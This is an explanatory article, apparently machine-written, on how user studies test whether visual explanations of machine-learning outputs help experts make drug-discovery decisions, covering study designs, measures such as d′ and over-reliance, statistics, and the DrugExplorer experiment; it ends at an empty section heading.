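# User studies of visual explanations: do they help people make better discovery decisions?

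## Discovery decisions and the explanations meant to help them

A visual explanation is a picture that indicates why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A heatmap, for instance, colours the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. Researchers build visual explanations for many kinds of user, including scientists. Models now propose drug uses, molecules and patterns in data much faster than laboratories can check them, so scientists have to choose which to investigate. A discovery decision is a person's choice to pursue or drop a candidate finding before anyone knows whether it is true. User studies test whether visual explanations improve these decisions, usually by comparing how well people judge a model's outputs with and without the pictures.

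### A ranked list and a limited budget

Kleefstra syndrome is a rare genetic disease that causes speech delay, autism and poor muscle tone in childhood. A specialist looking for an existing drug that might help could use TxGNN, a model that Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) describe in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*. TxGNN can rank 7,957 approved and experimental drugs for any of 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug. It ranks zolpidem first for Kleefstra syndrome.

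Zolpidem is a sleeping pill, so it seems an odd choice for a child whose brain is already underactive. But TxGNN also displays a chain of links from the drug to the disease through a gene called *GABRG2*, and Huang and colleagues read the chain as a hint that the drug might ease autistic symptoms. They also point to anecdotes and some clinical studies in which zolpidem briefly roused people with severe brain injuries or developmental disorders. The specialist can test perhaps a handful of drugs, and she has to decide from this evidence whether zolpidem should be one of them.

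In *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, Wang, Huang and colleagues built DrugExplorer, an explanation tool for people in her position. A predicted drug still has to pass through cell experiments, animal experiments and clinical trials. They estimate that a wholly new drug takes 13 to 15 years and two to three billion dollars to develop, and that a repurposed one might need half the time and a quarter of the money, which is still hundreds of millions of dollars.

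Experts using the newest systems face the same choice. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe Co-Scientist, a system built on Google's Gemini language model. They gave cancer specialists its 30 top-ranked ideas for treating acute myeloid leukaemia with existing drugs. The specialists chose five, and three of those suppressed leukaemia cells in a dish. In a second round, restricted to drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease, they chose three and one worked. Co-Scientist gives its reasons in text, so the study does not test visual explanations, but it does involve the kind of decision that matters here. Gottweis and colleagues also stress that success in a dish does not guarantee benefit in a patient, so even the specialists' successful choices were only provisionally right.

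### Why discovery is harder than checking a model's homework

Many people now make decisions with a model's advice, such as a radiologist reading a scan or a bank officer reviewing a loan. Discovery differs from most of these cases, first because most candidates fail. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, model drug research as a series of filters and assume that candidates that could never win approval vastly outnumber those that could. A good model improves the odds without reversing them. In tests on one large collection of cancer cell lines, *Establishing predictive machine learning models for drug responses* reports that only 2.5% of selective drugs (those that act on few cell lines) were hits, against 19.3% among the model's top ten suggestions. Despite this large gain, roughly four in five suggestions were still wrong. When the same work counted all drugs, including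 those that kill most cells, about nine of the top ten were active. The poor odds therefore apply to the selective drugs, which are the interesting candidates.

The expert also cannot look up the answer. *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks* describes a manual check of a model's ten highest-ranked drugs for each of 15 diseases. The literature already contained an association for 31.3% of the drug-disease pairs and none for 51.3%. Further reading cannot settle whether a pair with no reported association is a discovery or a mistake.

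A false lead takes up laboratory time until an experiment rules it out, and Scannell and Bosley note that the cost per surviving candidate rises at every stage. If the expert rejects a true lead, no later stage can correct the mistake, because in their scheme only accepted candidates go on to the next test. The leukaemia experiment had the same limitation, since its five tests could not show how many of the other 25 drugs would have worked.

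Some arithmetic from Scannell and Bosley makes clear what a visual explanation would have to do. Let A be the number of candidates that would succeed and U the number that would not. After one round of yes-or-no decisions, the ratio of good to bad candidates among the survivors is

(A / U) × (true positive rate / false positive rate),

where the true positive rate is the share of good candidates that get a yes and the false positive rate is the share of bad ones that do. Take an invented case with 10 good candidates among 1,000. An expert who accepts 60% of the good and 20% of the bad sends 6 good and 198 bad ones to the laboratory. Now add a picture that makes her half again as willing to accept everything. She sends 9 good and 297 bad. She has found three more true leads, but each costs as much as before, and she could have had much the same result by relaxing her standards without any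 picture. A picture that left her at 60% and cut the false acceptances to 10% would send 6 good and 99 bad, at about half the cost per true lead. Only in the second case did the explanation help her tell good from bad.

Even a small improvement of this kind could matter a lot. Scannell and Bosley treat an experienced chemist's "gut feelings" as a measure that can guide a project, as laboratory assays do. Across much of the range they simulated, raising the correlation between such a measure and the final outcome by 0.1 increased the share of yes decisions that were correct more than screening ten times as many candidates did. They did not study explanations, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation, but it does explain why people would build these tools for experts who already have a ranked list.

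### Three things an expert might want from the picture

The specialist with the zolpidem prediction is judging a proposed candidate. *molIEreVIS* (Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) describes how drug-repurposing experts at the company Boehringer Ingelheim make such judgments. They scan the ranked list for anything that conflicts with what they know, read the evidence behind a shortlist, then check the remaining candidates against outside knowledge. One participant in the paper's small user study found a drug's original use near the top of its list and took that as a good sign. The reaction is understandable, but finding a known use gives little support to the new suggestions further down. As *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer’s disease* points out, a model can recover familiar drugs merely because they were in the data used to build it.

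Finding a flaw in the model or its data is a different task from judging one candidate. Alnouri and colleagues give an example from their own tool, which draws the evidence for a prediction as a flow from raw data to final score. For a psoriasis treatment, the diagram showed a small amount of opposing gene-activity data and a much larger amount in favour, but the two nearly cancelled out after the step that puts all evidence on a common scale. That step was distorting the balance, and someone who saw only the final score would have had no reason to suspect it. The designers walked through this example themselves, so it shows that the diagram can expose such a fault, but not whether an ordinary user would notice it.

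Scientists may also want to learn something new from a model that is useful beyond the prediction itself. *MolExplain* (Dhararag and Cashman, 2026) recalls the case of halicin, an antibiotic candidate that a neural network identified. The network did not explain why halicin should kill bacteria, and finding out took separate experiments. The paper's tool highlights the parts of a molecule that drive a prediction. In the demonstration, it highlighted a chemical feature that chemists already knew mattered, which is encouraging for the method but is not new knowledge.

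A picture could help with one of these tasks but not another. For example, a diagram that helps a chemist reject a single bad candidate may be useless for noticing that the whole dataset is skewed.

### How the pictures are made

A heatmap is an overlay that marks the parts of an input that a method scores as important to the output. On a photograph or scan, the method typically estimates how much the output would change if each pixel or region changed. MolExplain predicts whether a ring-shaped protein fragment can cross a cell membrane and makes a heatmap of the molecule to explain the prediction. It first turns the molecule into 2,048 yes-or-no entries, each recording whether a certain small arrangement of atoms is present. A standard technique called SHAP then scores how far each entry pushed the prediction up or down. The software divides each score equally among the atoms in the matching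 arrangement, adds up each atom's shares and smooths the totals into colour, with red for "helps it cross" and blue for "hinders". The colours are rescaled for every molecule, so a deep blue patch marks the worst part of that molecule but may hinder crossing very little compared with parts of other molecules.

Graph paths suit models that learn from a knowledge graph, a network in which the points are drugs, genes and diseases and the lines are known relations between them. TxGNN uses a method called GraphMask, which gives each line an importance between 0 and 1 and keeps those that matter to the prediction. The display then joins the important lines into paths from drug to disease. In a textbook path that Wang and colleagues give for ibuprofen, the drug blocks the enzyme COX, COX feeds the arachidonic acid pathway, and that pathway produces pain. Software can also show the same information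 as a list of important neighbouring points or as a subgraph, a group of connected points.

Other explanations work by comparison. Example images are training cases that the model represents as similar to the input. Prototypes are typical cases or fragments that a model has learned to compare new inputs with. For a concept score, a researcher collects examples of a human concept such as "irregular border", finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with it, and measures how strongly that pattern affects the output. Altered images come from a second program, which edits the input step by step until the model changes its answer, so the viewer can compare the two versions.

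### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. It can have either property without the other.

For DrugExplorer, Wang and colleagues tried several ways of extracting paths and chose GraphMask for its high fidelity, so there is fair reason to think its paths reflect what drove the model's predictions. One kind of path ran from the disease to a protein, then to a part of the body, a second protein and finally the drug. A medical professional in their study dismissed it as "more like a correlation rather than a causation". The path may well have been faithful to the model, but it was weak biology, and an expert who sees that has learned something useful about the prediction. If the software had instead shown a tidy mechanism, like the ibuprofen one, that the model had never used, the expert would have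 liked the explanation better and trusted the drug for a reason unrelated to the model.

A visual explanation that accurately reflects the model can still mislead readers who take it as a description of nature. In DrugExplorer, line thickness shows importance to the prediction, but Wang and colleagues warn that users can easily mistake it for the strength of a biological effect.

### What a computed score leaves out

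Developers can estimate faithfulness without recruiting study participants. When Huang and colleagues kept only the lines their method had marked as important, about 15% of the graph, the model's accuracy score barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.886 out of 1. When they kept only the other 85%, it fell to 0.628. They also checked that the importance values stayed stable under random changes to the graph. These results are good evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model.

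*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do all or part of the real task, and researchers measure whether they find more errors or more new facts. A human-grounded evaluation also involves people but simplifies the task. Laypeople might choose the better of two explanations, or look at an explanation and guess what the model will output. A functionally-grounded evaluation, such as the TxGNN test above, involves no people and relies on a formal measure. Its results are not evidence that a person decides better, which is why this field needs user studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this last kind is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of explanation. Their open problems include determining which formal measures predict success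 in which real tasks.

A more faithful visual explanation may not always lead to better decisions. A faithfulness score compares the explanation with the model, so a faithful explanation of a badly mistaken model still scores well. The score also doesn't measure how people read the explanation. Wang and colleagues used one algorithm to produce paths, neighbour lists and subgraphs, and their participants were significantly more accurate with the paths than with the neighbour lists.

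Evaluations at the top level remain scarce. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, calls them rare in its field because they take a long time and apply to only one use. They are also difficult to run for discovery, because researchers need to know the answer to mark a participant right or wrong, and in a true discovery decision nobody knows it. Most studies therefore use cases with known answers or simpler tasks, and people disagree about what the results mean. One interpretation is that visual explanations help when they fit the way the expert already reasons. Another is that they mainly persuade people to accept more of what the model proposes, whether or not it is right. A third is that most studies do not show whether explanations help, because they measure something other than the quality of a discovery decision.

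## How the studies are designed and what they measure

In a typical study, participants look at model outputs, some right and some wrong, and decide whether to accept each one. Some participants also see a visual explanation. The researchers check everyone's decisions against an answer key and compare the groups. The result depends heavily on where the answer key comes from, which groups the researchers compare, and what they count as a good score.

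### Where the answer key comes from

Researchers can imitate discovery by withholding known discoveries from the model. For example, they could delete the links between certain drugs and the diseases those drugs treat, train a model on the remaining data, and ask experts to judge its proposals as if the treatments were still unknown. A proposal that matches a deleted link counts as correct. This comes close to the real decision, but an expert may remember that the drug works, in which case the explanation does not affect her answer. Also, if the researchers mark every proposal without a known link as wrong, they penalise participants who correctly accept a treatment that has not yet been confirmed.

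Answer keys contain this kind of error even for easy questions. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions about photographs. For one picture of skyscrapers, the key listed phrases such as "tall buildings" and "city landscape". A model reasonably inferred "downtown Toronto" from a bank's logo on a tower, but its answer was scored as wrong.

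Researchers can judge participants' decisions much more reliably when they plant a flaw in the model themselves. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a model for estimating bone age could learn the tag instead of the bones. The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the question. To check whether a model depended on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups and measured how often the prediction switched to "pre-puberty". They counted a model as flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if the rate stayed below 10% for every planted feature and every class. In their user study, participants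 rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use.

Because the researchers chose the flaw themselves, they know exactly which models deserve a low rating, but the faults in a real drug dataset may be subtler than a tag in the corner of an image. Participants also rate whole models. A heatmap that helps them spot a bad model might still not help them choose between two candidates suggested by a good one.

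Later laboratory results show whether a candidate works, which is what matters in discovery, but laboratories mostly test the candidates that experts accepted. As with the untested ideas in the leukaemia study, nobody learns how many good candidates the experts rejected. A fair test of an explanation would also need experiments on a sample of the rejected candidates, but the expense is hard to justify when most of them will fail.

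Participants' answers are much easier to mark when the items have known labels, as with collections of bird photographs, skin lesions or hotel reviews. Judging these items is a proxy task, a simpler task that stands in for the real decision.

### What each comparison isolates

A full design has four conditions. Some participants work without the model, some see only its output (the prediction-only condition), some see the output with an explanation, and some see it with a placebo explanation, which looks like a real one but contains no useful information.

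Comparing people who work alone with the prediction-only group shows how much the model's prediction helps. If researchers only compare unaided people with people who see both a prediction and a heatmap, they cannot separate the heatmap's effect from the prediction's. When the model outperforms the participants, almost any display of its advice will look helpful.

The effect of an explanation is the difference in results between people who see it along with the model's prediction and people who see only the prediction. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of user studies of heatmaps, found that 55.9% of the studies included a condition without an explanation. The others can show that one kind of heatmap works better than another, but not that either works better than no heatmap.

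Even when people do better with a visual explanation than with the prediction alone, the gain may have little to do with what the picture shows. People may slow down because there is more on the screen, or take the model more seriously because it looks sophisticated. A placebo, such as a heatmap with random highlights, should have much the same effect, so some studies include one. Lai and Tan used random heatmaps in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, and He and colleagues showed one group a "confidence" score that was just a random number. Researchers still need the prediction-only group, because a placebo can make decisions worse. If random highlights look absurd to an expert and make her distrust good predictions, the real heatmap will beat the placebo even if it is no better than showing no heatmap.

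A prediction-only group does not make sense in some studies. In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), participants saw four possible classifications of an image, each with its explanation, and picked the one they thought was right. The researchers hid the class names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about birds. Without the explanations, participants would have had no basis for choosing, so the researchers compared their accuracy with the 25% expected from random guessing. This comparison shows whether the explanations contain usable information, but not what they would add for an expert who also sees the class names.

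Participants can also be compared with the accept-all score, the accuracy they would get by agreeing with every model output. This score can be calculated without running a study on people. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Lai and Tan's experiment the model was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, barely better than chance. The accept-all score was therefore 87%. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use a closely related baseline, the better of always following the model and always following the person. They found that participants fell short of it in every condition they reanalysed, and concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to showing whether people and a model do better together. In a study like that, anything that makes people agree with the model more often will raise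 their accuracy, whether or not they understand it.

### Who sees what, and how often the model is wrong

In a between-subject study each participant sees one condition, and in a within-subject study each participant sees all of them. The within-subject design needs fewer people because it compares each participant's own results across conditions, so differences in how careful participants are affect the comparison less. Its weakness is that participants can carry what they learn in one condition into the next. For example, someone who notices from the heatmaps that a model relies on the corner of the image will remember this after the heatmaps are removed.

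Researchers use counterbalancing to spread the effects of practice and tiredness evenly across conditions. Half the participants start with explanations and half without, and each case appears with an explanation for some people and without one for others. However, participants who start with explanations can still use what they learned from them in the condition without explanations, which makes the explanations look less useful than they are. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, includes order and learning effects in its checklist for this reason.

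Mixed designs are the most common, making up 47.6% of the studies in the review of heatmaps. In a typical example, *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), each participant saw only one of nine explanation types, but everyone judged four correct and four wrong answers.

Researchers deliberately use equal numbers of right and wrong outputs because they need wrong ones to find out whether people accept them, and a good model does not produce many. He and colleagues used a model that was right on 69.6% of one set of questions, then picked 100 questions on which it was right exactly half the time. The participants in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* did not know that half the answers were wrong. A person who reasonably expects a decent model will accept too many answers under these conditions and look more gullible than she would be at work.

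In discovery, by contrast, a model may be wrong about most of what it proposes. An expert who knows this will be suspicious by habit, and an explanation may affect her differently than it would a volunteer who has just watched the model get three out of four right. Only 13.2% of the heatmap studies varied the model's accuracy, so the rest give no direct evidence of how their results would change with a different error rate.

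Researchers also have to decide when to show the model's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow a model's advice when they should. Twenty asked for the participant's own answer first and then allowed a change, while four showed the advice straight away. Some of those four were part of larger projects that used both methods. Asking first lets researchers see whether the advice changed anyone's mind, but it may also make people stubborn because they have already committed to an answer. Guo and colleagues report that Fogliato and colleagues compared the two methods in an experiment on predicting re-arrests and found no clear difference in accuracy. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment covered only one task, and few chemists record their own judgment of every molecule before looking at the model's list.

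### Accuracy and reliance

Accuracy, the share of decisions that match the answer key, is the most common measure in Raees and Papangelis's review, reported in 16 of the 22 experiments. It counts correct acceptances and correct rejections equally, so it cannot show which kind of decision improved. In discovery, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections have very different consequences, as described in the first section.

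Over-reliance is the share of the model's wrong outputs that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of its correct outputs that they reject. Thirteen of the experiments measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance. Either measure can mislead without the other. An explanation that made people suspicious of everything would reduce over-reliance and look like a success if under-reliance weren't measured. Something similar happened with He and colleagues' random score. People who saw it accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 60.7% for people who saw no score, but they also rejected more of the correct ones, and the two groups were almost equally accurate (59.9% and 59.1%).

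Studies also define over-reliance differently. The usual definition includes cases in which a participant reaches a wrong answer on her own and keeps it after the model gives the same answer. Schemmer and colleagues proposed counting only cases where the person and the model disagree at first. Their "relative AI reliance" is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong switches to the model's correct answer, and "relative self-reliance" is the share in which a person who started out right resists the model's wrong one. Raees and Papangelis found this approach in ten of their 22 experiments. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) cites work that defines over-reliance as asking for the model's help when the model is less reliable than the user. Comparing over-reliance across papers therefore requires checking what each one counted.

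### Separating judgement from willingness

None of these measures, taken alone, answers the question that matters most for discovery, which is whether people got better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. This ability is called discrimination, and the standard measure of it comes from signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

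H is the share of correct outputs that people accept, and F is the share of wrong outputs they accept. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

The idea behind the formula is that every proposal leaves the person with some impression of how convincing it is. Correct proposals are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap, and the person accepts whatever passes her threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she accepts more of both kinds and d′ stays the same. It rises only if the gap between the two groups widens. A d′ of 0 means that she accepts wrong outputs as often as correct ones. The usual measure of the threshold is

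c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

and a negative c means that she leans towards accepting.

An accuracy score can conceal a lot. In an invented example, a model makes 40 proposals, 30 of them correct, and the same kind of people judge them with and without explanations.

| Invented example | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals accepted | 24 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Wrong proposals accepted (over-reliance) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
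| Correct proposals rejected (under-reliance) | 20% | about 3% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 77.5% |
| d′ | about 1.10 | about 0.99 |
| c | about −0.29 | about −1.34 |

Without explanations, H is 0.8 and F is 0.4, so d′ is 0.842 − (−0.253), or about 1.10. With them, H is 0.967 and F is 0.8, so d′ is 1.834 − 0.842, or about 0.99. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points, so a paper could truthfully report that explanations improved people's decisions. But over-reliance doubled, and discrimination, if anything, got slightly worse. Accuracy rose because people accepted more proposals and three-quarters of the proposals were correct. Accepting every proposal would have scored 75%, the same as people scored without explanations.

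Now suppose that the same people, with the same habits, judge 100 discovery candidates of which only 10 are true. Without explanations, they accept 8 true candidates and 36 false ones, so about 18% of the candidates they send to the laboratory are true. With explanations, they accept nearly 10 true candidates and 72 false ones, and the share falls to about 12%. The laboratory makes fewer than two extra discoveries and has 36 extra failures. Accuracy, which rose in the study, falls here from 62% to about 28%.

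The calculation assumes that people would keep the same acceptance rates when most candidates are bad, though they might well become stricter. But it shows why an accuracy gain in a study with mostly correct outputs may not carry over to discovery. The result of Scannell and Bosley's formula from the first section depends on the ratio of H to F, which fell here from 2 to about 1.2.

The measure d′ also has problems. If a participant accepts every correct output, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. A common repair adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, uses this repair. In the invented example, the repair lowers both values of d′ slightly and leaves their order unchanged. The formula also assumes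 that impressions of correct and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width. Researchers who doubt this can use A′, which does not assume bell curves and runs from 0.5, for no discrimination, to 1. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses A′ for systems that explain their recommendations.

The definitions of H and F can also differ between studies, so readers have to check them. Berger and colleagues calculate both only for cases where the person and the model initially disagreed. Across their ten datasets, people switched to the model's answer an average of 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43, which isn't comparable with a d′ calculated from all outputs because it excludes every case where the person and the model agreed from the start.

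In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 participants judged whether sets of 16 words contained a certain theme. H here refers to finding a theme that was really there, not to accepting advice. People who got the model's recommendation, with or without an explanation, needed less evidence before they said yes than people who worked alone, but neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed reliably between the conditions. An ordinary comparison of scores would therefore have missed this change. The change was in how people judged the puzzle, not directly in how readily they accepted the model's errors.

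Guo and colleagues separate willingness from judgement in another way, by asking what each costs. Let R be the best average score anyone could get by choosing perfectly, case by case, between the person's answer and the model's. Let Rᵐ be the best score that someone could get while following the model exactly as often as the participants did in cases of disagreement, and let B be the participants' actual score. Then

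reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ and discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ,

where Δ is the gap between R and the baseline of always following the same party. Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with a model's help. Explanations had brought no measurable improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people were relying on the model too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did over-rely on the model, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following the model on the wrong questions, so an explanation that only made people more cautious would hardly have helped. The method's weak point is R, which is hard to estimate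 when every question is different, and the estimate can easily overfit the data. Guo and colleagues also tried a more conservative estimate and reached the same conclusions.

### Time, confidence and trust

Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a quick decision may mean that the picture was clear or that the participant didn't bother with it. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received a bare recommendation took 28.9 seconds per puzzle, while people who explored the evidence without any recommendation took 48.5, with no reliable difference in accuracy. For an expert about to commit months of laboratory work, saving 20 seconds is a negligible benefit, and the harm from the lower threshold that came with the recommendation could far outweigh it.

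Confidence is more useful if researchers check it against the answers. People are well calibrated if about 70% of the candidates they rate as 70% likely turn out to be true. The Brier score puts a number on this. For N candidates it is

(1/N) Σ (p − o)²,

where p is the probability the person gave and o is 1 if the candidate was true and 0 if it was not. A person who says 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

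The Brier score is misleading when true candidates are rare. If 10 in 100 are true, an expert who gives every candidate a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a score of 0.09, which looks excellent even though she can't tell which ten to test. The score rewards both calibration and discrimination, so researchers have to measure discrimination separately to find out whether an explanation helps people choose.

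Researchers can measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system or by watching whether they follow it. Questionnaires are easier to run, and nearly all of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review include ratings of some kind, such as confidence, usefulness or trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), which tested written explanations from a language model alongside visual ones, relies on such ratings. In one analysis of 119 participants, self-rated understanding rose by about 0.37 points on a five-point scale and self-rated trust by about 0.26. These ratings do not show whether participants understood more or had good reason to trust the system.

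People often misjudge how well they understand an explanation method. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding of one out of five. The average rating was 3.7 before the task, 3.8 after it, and 3.5 once participants had seen their scores on the task. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

Measures of behaviour include how often people accept the model's output, how often they change their own answer to match it, how quickly they accept it, and how far a numerical estimate moves towards its advice. These measures are closer to a real decision than a rating is. A person can distrust a system and follow it anyway because she has nothing better, or trust it highly because it keeps agreeing with her. Frequent acceptance is a good sign only if the outputs are good, and in the invented example frequent acceptance was the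 problem.

### Participants and cases are both samples

If 50 people each judge the same 40 images, the study collects 2,000 decisions, but they are not independent. One participant may accept nearly everything, and nearly everyone may misjudge the same image. The researchers want to draw conclusions about people and images in general, so both the participants and the images are samples.

A study needs enough participants and enough cases, because more of one does not make up for a shortage of the other. Berger and colleagues' datasets include ten experienced doctors who each judged 504 colonoscopy cases, and 304 volunteers who judged a pool of 54 videos, half of them deepfakes. The medical data cover many cases but only ten doctors, who may not be typical. Adding volunteers to the deepfake data would not make up for having only 54 videos.

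An analysis that ignores differences between cases can produce a confident but false result. If the images shown with heatmaps happen to be slightly easier than the ones shown without, each extra participant makes the researchers more certain of a difference that the heatmaps didn't cause. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) points out that the false positive rate can approach 100% in this way as the number of participants grows. Rotating the images between conditions removes the difference in difficulty, but an explanation may still happen to work unusually well on the particular images in the study.

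A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of sample at once. It estimates the average effect of the explanation while allowing each person and each case to differ from the average. A version suited to discovery decisions is

z(probability of accepting) = a + b·E + d·C + g·(E × C) + person + case,

where E is 1 if the participant sees an explanation and C is 1 if the output is correct. Here b is the change in willingness to accept wrong outputs, d is the value of d′ without explanations, and g is the change in d′ that explanations bring. In the invented example, leaving aside differences between people and cases, b is about 1.1 and g about −0.1. A study that wants to show better judgement needs a positive g.

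*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations in clinical decisions, tested whether its statistical models needed terms for both the participant and the image. The models fitted significantly worse without them (p < .0001). Kim and colleagues used a simpler method, running t-tests on participants' averages. This accounts for differences between people, but strictly speaking the conclusions apply only to the images they used.

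The effect of an explanation can also vary between people. The planned analysis in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* assumed that the effect was the same for everyone, which can make a result look more certain than it is. When the researchers dropped this assumption, the effect varied between people by about as much as its average size, and those who had given low ratings without an explanation gained the most.

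### When a study finds no difference

Many of these studies report that explanations made no significant difference. The explanations may have had no effect, or the studies may have been too small to detect one.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, individual scores often had a standard deviation of around 30 percentage points, and each experiment had 50 participants, which the researchers call relatively few. With that much variation and two groups of 50, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 6 points. Such a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 17 points. Detecting a 5-point effect with the same reliability would take around 560 people in each group. The experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review average 309 participants in total, most of them laypeople, and a study of specialists will rarely come near that number.

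Over-reliance is even harder to measure precisely, because only the wrong outputs count towards it, and each person in the invented example sees just ten of them. One person's d′ from the 40 proposals would have a standard error of roughly 0.5, so a drop from 1.10 to 0.99 would be indistinguishable from noise in an individual and would need a large group to confirm. The doubling of over-reliance would be detectable with far fewer people.

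Scoring answers only as right or wrong can also hide an effect. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) describes experiments in which people predicted what an AI would do. With right-or-wrong scoring, the researchers found no significant result in either a new study with 86 participants or an older one with 124, but they did find one when they measured how far off each prediction was. Finer scoring helps little if a task is so easy that everyone succeeds or so hard that everyone fails.

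For a null result to be convincing, researchers should say how large a difference would matter and show that their data rule it out. A p-value above 0.05 is not enough. Berger and colleagues do something like this when they compare ways of combining human and machine judgements. They treat any difference within one percentage point as practically zero, then calculate the probability that the true difference is larger. In discovery, the size that matters would depend on the cost of a failed experiment.

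Preregistration also helps. Researchers file their hypothesis, sample size, main outcome, exclusions and analysis before they collect any data. Without such a plan, a team that measures accuracy, over-reliance, time, confidence and several kinds of trust has many chances to find an effect by luck. With ten independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 40%. If trust changes but accuracy doesn't, the team may be tempted to write the paper about trust. A team that named accuracy as its main outcome in advance has to report that it did not change. The plan also shows that the team did not stop collecting data as soon as it liked the result. Preregistration doesn't make up for a small sample, however, and an experiment with 15 people in each group is still inconclusive.

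## The view that explanations help when they match how experts reason

On this view, whether a visual explanation helps depends largely on whether it matches how experts reason. A pharmacologist explaining why ibuprofen relieves pain describes a chain of events from the drug through an enzyme to the symptom. If a model's explanation takes the same form, she can check each link against what she knows. If it takes another form, such as a long list of related genes, she has to assemble the chain herself before she can judge it. People who hold this view can accept that many explanations fail in user studies and attribute the failures to pictures that did not suit their readers.

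Wang and colleagues built DrugExplorer on this principle. They call the way an expert would explain something in her own field a "domain explanation", and they want designers to work that out before choosing a type of picture. In their experience, designers usually start with whichever explanation technique is popular among machine-learning researchers.

With help from biomedical collaborators, the researchers ranked three formats for explaining drug-repurposing predictions by how closely each resembles an expert's reasoning. Paths came first because they look like mechanisms. Subgraphs came second because they may contain a sensible path, but the reader has to find it. Lists of important neighbouring points, or nodes, came last because they mostly reflect how the network passes information internally. If the view is right, experts should judge predictions best with paths and worst with node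 lists.

### The DrugExplorer experiment

Twelve medical professionals took part: five clinical researchers and five practising physicians, all with medical degrees, and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. Each judged 16 drug-disease pairs that the model had proposed as treatments, of which 12 were correct and 4 were wrong. For every pair, participants decided whether the drug could treat the disease and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 5, while the software recorded how long they took.

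Each participant worked under all four conditions, with four pairs in each. Three conditions showed explanations, one each as paths, a subgraph and node lists, and the prediction-only condition showed just the model's confidence score. Wang and colleagues produced all three displays from the output of a single algorithm, so a difference between them should come from the presentation, not the explanation method. They randomised the order of pairs and conditions and counterbalanced both across participants.

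With 12 people judging four pairs each, every condition collected 48 judgments. The counts in the table follow from the published averages.

| Condition | Accuracy | Right answers out of 48 | Average time per pair | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 0.792 | 38 | 58 seconds | 3.54 |
| Subgraph | 0.667 | 32 | 92 seconds | 3.17 |
| Node lists | 0.542 | 26 | 93 seconds | 2.69 |
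| Prediction-only | 0.542 | 26 | 18 seconds | 2.38 |

Wang and colleagues ran a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages differ across conditions by more than the variation within each person's results would produce. They found significant differences in accuracy, time and confidence. They then compared the conditions in pairs using Tukey's test. Participants were significantly more accurate and more confident with paths than with node lists or the bare prediction. Accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between paths and subgraphs, but participants were significantly faster with paths. Neither subgraphs nor node lists significantly improved accuracy or confidence over the bare prediction.

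(The paper describes paths as significantly better than the prediction-only condition on time as well. That must be loose wording, since participants took about three times as long with paths, as the researchers had expected.)

These results support the view quite well. Average accuracy follows the order the ranking implies, apart from the tie at the bottom. The timings also count against the alternative explanation that any picture helps by making people slow down and think. Participants spent the longest on node lists and subgraphs, but they were right no more often with node lists than with a number they looked at for 18 seconds.

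### What participants did with displays that didn't fit

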